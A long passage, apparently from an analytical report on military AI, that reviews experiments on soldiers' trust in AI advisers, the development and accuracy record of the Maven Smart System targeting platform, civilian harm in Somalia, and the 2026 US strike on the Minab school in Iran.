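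The comparison group from the public switched at almost the same rate whichever description they read, 11.7% and 11.4%. Across all nine countries, the label did raise switching, but by less than two percentage points and mainly among people who already trusted AI. Its effect also seems to have depended on skill. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low practice scores switched at about the same rate for both.

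Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was certainly reasonable, because outside an experiment a system that has been tested extensively is usually better than one that has not, and the cadets had no other information about the adviser's record.

But calibration depends on actual performance, and the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, because the correctness of the advice varied at random regardless of the label. The experiment shows that the cadets believed the label, but it cannot show that believing it improved their decisions.

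The figures of 8.5% and 4.6% also combine right and wrong advice. The label might have prompted cadets to look at the aircraft again and switch only if they now agreed with the adviser, or it might have made them more willing to accept any advice, including wrong advice. In the second case, they would accept wrong advice about 1.85 times as often, so a tested system would need an error rate at least 46% lower than an untested one to let no more errors through. Good testing might achieve that by exposing faults that engineers then fix, but the label does not show that it has.

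The label also doesn't include a test result, and a system can be tested extensively and still do badly. The cadets read nothing about how often the adviser had been wrong, and seem to have assumed that the tests went well. They did read that the testing covered "these conditions". An officer who hears only that a targeting program has been tested may not know whether the tests took place in open desert or in a crowded town.

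### Israeli soldiers and civilian harm

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about approving strikes rather than identifying aircraft. The political scientists Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. They compared intelligence from the system with that from human officers in two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total.

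*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The experimenters found no evidence of automation bias, although critics of military AI often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Shereshevsky does not say how large the difference was, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

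This is the most direct evidence so far that military personnel can be averse to algorithms in targeting. It carries more weight than the West Point figure of 44.4%, because it compares people's responses to two sources and does not treat every unchanged answer as a rejection. Whether the result counts as aversion still depends on the definition. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably better, and others use it for any general disapproval of algorithms. If the replica's recommendations were as sound as the officers', the participants judged them too harshly, but if real systems of this kind make more mistakes than intelligence officers, some extra doubt would be sensible.

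The comparison with human officers also limits what the result can show about overreliance. In a hypothetical case, soldiers might approve 60 of every 100 strikes based on false intelligence from an officer, and 50 of every 100 when it comes from a machine. An experiment comparing the sources would find algorithm aversion, even though soldiers approved half of the strikes based on the machine's false intelligence. To find out whether soldiers catch a system's errors, researchers would have to plant detectable errors and count how many participants approved.

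Explanations narrowed the difference, and participants who received more detailed information approved strikes at similar rates whichever source it came from. A reader summarising the paper in a comment on Schneier's blog wrote that the scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. According to the paper's abstract, such features also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

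That is encouraging if the details help people judge whether a recommendation is right. An analyst who reads that a building is a rocket store "because lorries stop there at night" can ask whether lorries would also stop at a bakery at night. But an explanation can also make a false recommendation more convincing. A smaller difference between the sources means aversion has fallen, but not necessarily that people have become better at spotting errors.

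The same reader noted that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. The number of approvals in wartime may therefore depend on attitudes to the enemy as well as to the machine.

Aversion to AI would not necessarily lead to fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. If soldiers approved all the targets from the human-led process but only one in ten from the AI system, they would still approve more than 1,800 AI-generated targets a year.

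### Random advice for a drone operator

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues got a very different result. In their two experiments, which had 558 participants according to the Houston Herald, people controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight photographs of targets, each for less than a second and marked as friend or foe, and then had to decide from memory whether to fire at one of them. After receiving an AI's assessment, they could change their decision.

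The AI's advice was random. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that participants knew the AI had limited abilities and could be wrong. Before the task, they saw pictures of civilians and of the devastation drone strikes cause. Even so, when the AI disagreed with them, they changed their decision about two-thirds of the time.

The Engineer reported instead that two-thirds of the participants let the AI influence them. That share could be high even if each person changed only one decision, so the share of disagreements in which participants changed their decisions is more informative.

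The 23% in the nine-country survey is also not directly comparable with the results of the aircraft experiments, because it is a share of all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The advice was effectively a coin toss, so it would have contradicted participants about half the time, and they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. Holbrook's participants still deferred more, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

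Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the task. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could see enough to work out the answer and overrule a bad adviser. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a photograph that had flashed past among seven others. They could not look again, so the only contradicting information they could neglect was their own uncertain recollection, and this is not a clear case of automation bias. Their position was closer to that of an analyst who cannot open the drone video and accepts the program's output because there is nothing else to go on.

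Holbrook recommends "a consistent application of doubt", which is good advice when a machine answers at random. But when a system is usually right, constant doubt would lead people to reject many correct warnings, including warnings that a building is a hospital.

### What senior officers say they trust

The people who decide how a military will use AI are older and more experienced than cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a fictional war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied in nine respects, such as the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it and how many civilians died.

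Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each feature's average effect. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest number reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control, and combining full autonomy with strikes reduced it further. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none.

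These officers did not trust AI blindly. One wrote that for strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." But their answers are also consistent with complacency. They trusted a system most when it was most precise, and in the laboratory people monitored very reliable automation badly. They also trusted a regulated system more, much as the cadets deferred more to a tested adviser. Both groups relied on an outside assurance, which helps only if the regulators or testers have done their work well.

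Lushenko measured officers' stated trust, not their behaviour. In an earlier experiment with Army aviators, trust did not predict how much they used automation. Lushenko's officers also rated the technology after reading how many civilians it had killed and how far it had contributed to the mission, whereas an analyst using a targeting system has to accept or reject a recommendation before knowing either.

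### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that people are more careful with a machine's advice when a mistake could kill someone. The Israeli results fit this explanation, since aversion was strongest where the expected harm was greatest. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes similar caution in medicine. In two experiments, people took longer to weigh advice from AI than from humans, apparently because they wanted more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing. In the second, they also agreed with the AI less often in difficult cases.

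Holbrook's participants, however, had seen pictures of civilians and the devastation that drone strikes cause, and still deferred to random advice. In the aircraft survey, too, people followed advice more in the harder rounds. So high stakes and difficult decisions do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. Whether they have any other basis for a decision seems to matter. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* lists the quality of the information and whether the advice agrees with a person's own view among the factors that may explain why people favour algorithms in some studies and humans in others.

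The stakes in all of these experiments were also imaginary. No participant could kill anyone or face an inquiry, and the cadets earned credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. A survey is a poor test of this because participants would not be blamed for their mistakes.

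Time pressure could prevent people from being cautious, since someone who wants more evidence before accepting a machine's advice may have to decide without it when a commander is waiting. The pathologists described earlier made larger errors under time pressure, but not more errors. The aircraft survey limited people to seven or ten seconds, but its harder rounds had both shorter limits and more hidden features, so it cannot separate the effect of time from that of missing information. None of these studies simulated working through a queue of targets for hours.

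The harm distrust can do depends on the kind of error it leads to. In the Israeli experiments, a participant who distrusted the machine could decline to strike, which protects civilians if the target is false. In air defence, the same distrust could mean ignoring a real missile. A soldier averse to algorithms could also dismiss a targeting system's warning that a building is a school. The Israeli results do not show whether people who are reluctant to kill on a machine's recommendation are equally reluctant to spare someone on that basis.

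The West Point experiment also did not test omission errors. When there was no advice, participants gave a single answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether the absence of a warning made them less watchful. For example, an analyst might question every building that a program flags but fail to look for an unmarked clinic next door.

The largest gap is that the cadets had little experience with any one adviser. Each cadet met an adviser in about nine rounds, and the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. The adviser's identity and label changed from round to round and half of the advice was wrong, so no adviser could build up a good record. In the 1993 laboratory experiments, by contrast, people used an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant, and they became poor at catching failures only after about 20 minutes.

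The aircraft experiments measure how people treat an unfamiliar adviser, and provide little evidence of how they would treat a program that has been right for a month. A unit could start out as sceptical as the Israeli participants and lose that scepticism as the program keeps making correct recommendations, much as the Israeli officer B. described with Lavender. To test whether this happens among soldiers, researchers would need to have the same people use a consistently accurate system for days or weeks before introducing an error.

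## Project Maven from first trials to permanent programme

The participants in these experiments spent minutes with an AI adviser, whereas American soldiers have used successive versions of the Maven Smart System, a targeting system, for years, long enough to find its faults and ask for changes. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch.

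*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. In the first demonstration, a model that a startup had built for $120,000 put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. By the end of 2017, the Maven team had algorithms running on drone footage in Somalia, but the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they sometimes found it useful, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. Disconnecting such a program was reasonable, but if the operators had left it off, they would have missed the person in the bushes.

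Google, an early partner, left the project after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype became the main platform for displaying Maven's detections. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. An official cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues said that US forces used Maven in February 2024 to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The official said that people double-checked Maven's recommendations and made the decisions to strike.

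### Four functions and their errors

The Maven Smart System does several jobs, and a good record at one is little evidence that it does the others well. The errors in this table are hypothetical examples, not recorded incidents.

| Function | What the software does | A possible error | What would measure its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks possible vehicles, people or buildings in images | Labels a tree as a lorry, or misses a lorry | Share of marks that are right, and share of objects found |
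| Data fusion | Combines reports from many sources on one map | Shows last month's position as current | Share of map entries with the right object, place and time |
| Ranking | Orders the targets, or the units that could strike them | Puts a mislabelled building at the top | Agreement with specialists who have seen all the evidence |
| Workflow | Passes a target from analyst to commander to firing unit | Drops an analyst's note of doubt on the way | Time taken, and how often reviewers get the evidence they need |

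*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. The platform combines these with other data, and in 2024 the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 sources. On one screen, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

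Blue boxes on the same display mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Like the no-strike list, they are only as complete as the records they are based on, but a user who has seen hundreds of correct yellow boxes may expect the blue ones to be just as reliable.

A correct detection can also lead to a disputed strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers driving home. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven detected the vehicle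 correctly, but no test of vehicle detection would show whether it was a threat.

In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's large language model, Claude, to classified networks, and Claude then became Maven's language model. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. Because a language model can produce fluent but false answers, its reliability needs to be measured separately. The errors may also change when the Pentagon changes supplier, which it decided to do in 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop limits on using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

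### What the accuracy figures measured

Maven's best-known performance figures, made public in 2024, concern object detection. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects in images about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. In poor conditions, such as snow, its rate could fall below 30%.

It is unclear what the 60% measures. It could be the share of objects in the images that were detected by Maven or, like Lavender's 90%, the share of its labels that were correct. An analyst would search unmarked images to catch missed objects and check the marks to catch wrong labels.

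If the figures are shares of objects found, analysts who searched every image themselves and also used Maven would find about 94% of objects, provided they and the software tended to miss different ones. That is optimistic, because snow or camouflage would probably make both miss the same objects. Analysts who looked only at the images Maven had marked would find at most 60%, or about 50% if they also overlooked 16% of the marked objects. Maven could therefore improve on unaided analysts' results or make them much worse, depending on whether analysts kept searching the images themselves.

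Nobody could search every image, however. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Finding half the objects in footage that would otherwise go unwatched is a large gain. The risk is that analysts assume an area without yellow boxes has been searched and found empty.

Maven's accuracy also varied greatly with the setting. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book describes models that were right 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain and at times below 10%. An analyst who had learned to trust Maven in Afghanistan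 would have badly overestimated its accuracy in the Philippines, even with years of experience.

Official descriptions were more favourable. In May 2024 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's computer vision, said that its models "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This statement and the 60% figure could both be true if they refer to different models, objects or images. But a soldier who had heard only the director's statement would have expected at least 84%, not the 60% found in the tests.

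These figures are now too old to describe the current system. CSIS writes that performance has "by all accounts" improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. This is plausible given how fast AI has advanced, but CSIS gives no accuracy figure, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison with human analysts. In an interview with NPR (2026), Manson said people had told her that the system's capacity for error could be limited rather well. She thought this needed continual testing.

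### Twenty people and two thousand

Newer figures mostly concern speed and volume. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, reports that about 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history.

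The result shows a large saving in labour. Staff had previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, and Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Removing that work could also improve accuracy, since staff can mistype any coordinate they copy by hand, and people who spend less time gathering data have more time to question it.

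But throughput, the number of targets a cell can process in a given time, doesn't show what share of those targets the cell identified correctly. Probasco gives no error rate for either group. The older cell worked in a real war, while the corps achieved its result in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where there were no civilians nearby and a wrong label couldn't kill anyone. The comparison therefore can't show that 20 people with Maven would notice as many mistakes as the larger staff, many of whom may have spotted errors while doing work that the software has since taken over.

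Army leaders hoped that units would use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to check it. That might be enough time to confirm that an object in open desert is a tank, but not to find out who now uses a building.

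Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of its recommendations are wrong and users catch half of the errors. By the earlier formula, users would miss 10 errors a day at the lower volume and 50 at the higher. Unless they caught a larger share, Maven's reliability would have to rise from 98% to 99.6% to keep the number at 10. Processing more targets does not necessarily mean striking more, but in the first 24 hours of the Iran war US forces used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no measurement of either.

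### Learning through exercises

The corps gave users more influence over Maven's development than they have in a traditional programme, which fixes its requirements years before soldiers receive anything. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020, soldiers and developers practised finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live weapons. They repeated a cycle of development, testing and feedback every 90 days. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the software and noting what frustrated them.

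The contracts suited this approach. About 70% of the funding came through a broad agency announcement, a research contract that let the corps set goals without fixing detailed requirements. At least 21 companies took part. ECS Federal, the contractor that coordinated them, could add a supplier quickly or drop one, and two companies sometimes competed on the same task. Another firm, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had managed its contracts well but should document its processes more thoroughly.

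Feedback corrected some expectations. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy decline, which Probasco considers justified scepticism. Their behaviour is close to calibrated trust, which Patriot crews lacked in 2003.

Soldiers could only report the failures they saw, though. A yellow box around a tree is an obvious mistake, but nothing draws attention to a tank that the software hasn't boxed. Exercises are the best place to find such omissions, because the organisers know where they put the targets and can count the ones that both the software and its users missed. Probasco's study, which deliberately leaves out details of the system, contains no such counts and no information on how often the exercises included decoys, wrecked vehicles or civilians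 near a target.

Leaders also measured progress in a way that favoured speed. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they met planned technical milestones. This let them abandon ideas that did not help soldiers, but it also meant that saving ten seconds could count as progress even if an analyst would have used that time to look for contrary evidence. Another review of Manson's book, in Inside Story, notes that the Maven team mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and seems to have paid little attention to reducing civilian casualties.

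Soldiers' early verdicts on AI for artillery were blunt and unfavourable, but confidence grew. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, though he had little indication of why the machine had flagged them. This resembles complacency, but it would be reasonable if the detections were nearly always right and someone else then examined each one thoroughly. A single account cannot settle which it was, and this one doesn't include how many wrong detections he accepted.

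The exercises therefore seem to have corrected faults that users could see, but also built confidence that may have extended to conditions nobody had tried. The trouble with snow and damaged tanks in Ukraine supports this, since both are ordinary in a European war but were evidently too rare in the training data. The 90-day cycle let developers respond, but it also kept the program changing, so within a few months an analyst could be overestimating or underestimating its weaknesses.

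### Permanent funding

For years, the version of Maven that the corps used had no guaranteed long-term funding. Some companies worked on it at a loss or before they had a contract, which many startups could not afford. On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, a US defence programme with formal status and its own line of funding. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), he promised "stable funding and resourcing" for developing the system and integrating it across the armed forces. The deadline was the end of the fiscal year in September, according to *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

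The memo also moved oversight of the system to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform, the Joint Fires Network. A permanent budget can pay for maintenance, training and testing that temporary research contracts might not cover. Permanent funding also makes the system harder to abandon if it performs poorly, because units will have built their procedures around it.

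In the parts of his case for the change that have become public, Feinberg cited funding, integration and faster decisions, but no new evidence of accuracy. An officer could easily mistake permanent status for evidence of accuracy, much as the West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser described as extensively tested.

Every regional command was already using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Most of these users cannot have spent years in Scarlet Dragon exercises watching algorithms fail in bad weather. Their version is more polished than the one early users had and probably has fewer visible faults, so they have had less reason to learn when to switch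 it off.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation, published in November 2026, is a rare attempt to look for Maven's effect on civilians. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the algorithms arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the figures needed to calculate the deaths per strike.

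| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but it is based on only about nine such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

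Three other changes are an obvious competing explanation for the larger number of strikes. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would hit its target and not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges all three changes in the investigation.

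The rule change came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, a rate of about 45 a year. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) counted 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The pace had therefore risen almost to its 2018 level before Maven could have had much effect. Maven might have contributed to a further rise in early 2019, when there were 28 strikes by mid-March. But Amnesty had already linked the looser rules to civilian deaths that Maven could not have caused. One strike, on 12 November 2017, killed three men who had gone to irrigate farmland (The Intercept, 2019).

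It is also unclear how many of the later strikes involved Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and according to Manson the operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so some of the 153 strikes may have taken place while it was installed but unused. Researchers would need the military's records of which strikes used Maven to make a convincing comparison between strikes with and without it, under the same rules and in similar places.

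The counts are disputed. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries have carried out strikes in Somalia, so Airwars may wrongly attribute some of them to the United States, though it could also attribute US strikes to other countries. AFRICOM denied Amnesty's findings in 2019 and said that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, spread false claims of civilian deaths and coerced residents into supporting those claims. But experts told The Intercept that looser targeting rules could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Monitors may have found more cases in the later period simply because Somalia was receiving more attention.

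Palantir responded to the 2026 investigation by saying that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterring war and protecting civilians, but it gave no figures for Somalia. The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. The article's more modest finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported than any claim that Maven increased harm. The figures can't show that Maven did damage because they don't separate its effects from those of looser rules in force around the same time. For the same reason, they would not reveal a benefit if Maven prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

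The investigation also concerns early image-recognition software, not the platform that US forces used against Iran. A similar study of the current system would be harder in at least one respect, because AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026). The same article, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the United States launched at least that many strikes there in the first 11 months of 2026.

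## The strike on the school in Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the building as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, but it had been a school for about a decade.

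The evidence points strongly to an American strike, although President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Satellite images and verified videos also showed a precision strike at about the same time as the attacks on the base. The CNN article *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published by KSL, describes photographs of fragments consistent with an American Tomahawk cruise missile, though CNN could not confirm that they came from the school.

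It is much less clear why nobody caught the error or whether trust in AI was part of the reason. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

### The base and the school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a summary of a CNN report. TribLive dates the new wall to about 2017. Around the same time, a watchtower disappeared and murals, mostly blue and pink, appeared on the walls, bright enough to be seen from space. Online maps labelled the building as a school, and the school had a website about its pupils and teachers. An image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the yard, according to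 袁's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a longer summary of CNN's findings for China's state news agency Xinhua.

Accounts differ on how American records described the building. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed it as part of the Guard's compound. One person told The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building was on record as a factory and was an approved target. Another person told the Post that an arms depot in the area was a target, but did not know whether the military had confused the two buildings.

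The difference matters for working out what went wrong. If the building had its own entry as a factory, someone had made a specific claim that a reviewer could have tested. If it was recorded only as one of many buildings on a naval base, perhaps nobody had ever asked what it was for.

### A note in the wrong tool

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told the Associated Press (AP) that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school, according to The Philadelphia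 Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

Outdated records were a familiar problem before anyone used a language model in targeting. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

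But old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, two or three years after the fence went up. They should have shown the fence, and perhaps the murals. 袁 instead describes the intelligence on the school as about ten years old, which would date it close to the conversion.

A reviewer could also have looked at an image from 2019 and seen nothing wrong. A walled building with a yard does not look much like a school to someone who expects a naval facility, and the new entrance is noticeable mainly when compared with an older image. Military experts make this point in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) about the human reviewers, who had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared images from different years.

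### Reviews before the war

The compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one chosen in advance, from a list the United States had built up over decades. Former military leaders told Albergotti that human reviewers would have rechecked such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a closer review with computer-vision software that compares images taken at different times. It is not publicly known whether they asked for one in this case.

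It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But vetting might not have helped if the agencies had consulted only the same database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns (Kaine, 2026).

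According to 袁's summary of CNN's July report, senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers for targets in a rush just before the war and in its first weeks. Analysts began with the targets they considered most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and had not updated many lower-priority records when the war started. That order made sense for protecting troops, especially since launchers and aircraft move. But a fixed building's use can also change, and mistakenly striking a low-priority target can do as much harm as mistakenly striking a high-priority one.

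Both MIDB and MARS carried clear warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. According to Common Dreams, senior officials received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources said commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency". CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

### The morning of 28 February

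It was a school day in Minab, and the sky was clear. At about 9:40 a.m., news came that Tehran was being bombed, and school staff began telephoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. The missiles hit at about 10:45, according to the Post's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer, while some families were still on their way. One father who spoke to an AP source had collected his son about ten minutes earlier, leaving behind two young relatives who were waiting for their own father.

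In the legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) writes that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three missiles hit the school. Bloomberg counted two Tomahawks. The AP could not verify the number of missiles, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners chose beforehand, so there was no approaching pilot who might have seen the children outside.

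The number of deaths also depends on the source.

| Source | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as the Post reported in March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor's final count | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 named |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Not stated in the press summaries |

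The CNN figure may come from a misunderstanding, because the AP reports that Iranian state media gave 168 as the total death toll, not the number of children killed. The two most detailed counts are close. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 26 school staff, and the prosecutor counted 26 teachers. The prosecutor's total includes an unborn child.

### An inquiry that stayed closed

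Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week and found the United States responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it.

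A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said both could have gone ahead at once. The general submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them for further examination and let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved. By 8 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to a White House figure that Klare cites. Officers planning those strikes could have used the interviews to look for similar errors in other records.

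The delay may have been political. One of Cohen's sources said senior officials feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The official defence is that the failures went back years and involved several organisations. That may be true, but after a strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

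Members of Congress from both parties asked for the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered one such demand in July. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a conclusion the State Department rejected as not credible. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the inquiry's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

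### From human error to several causes

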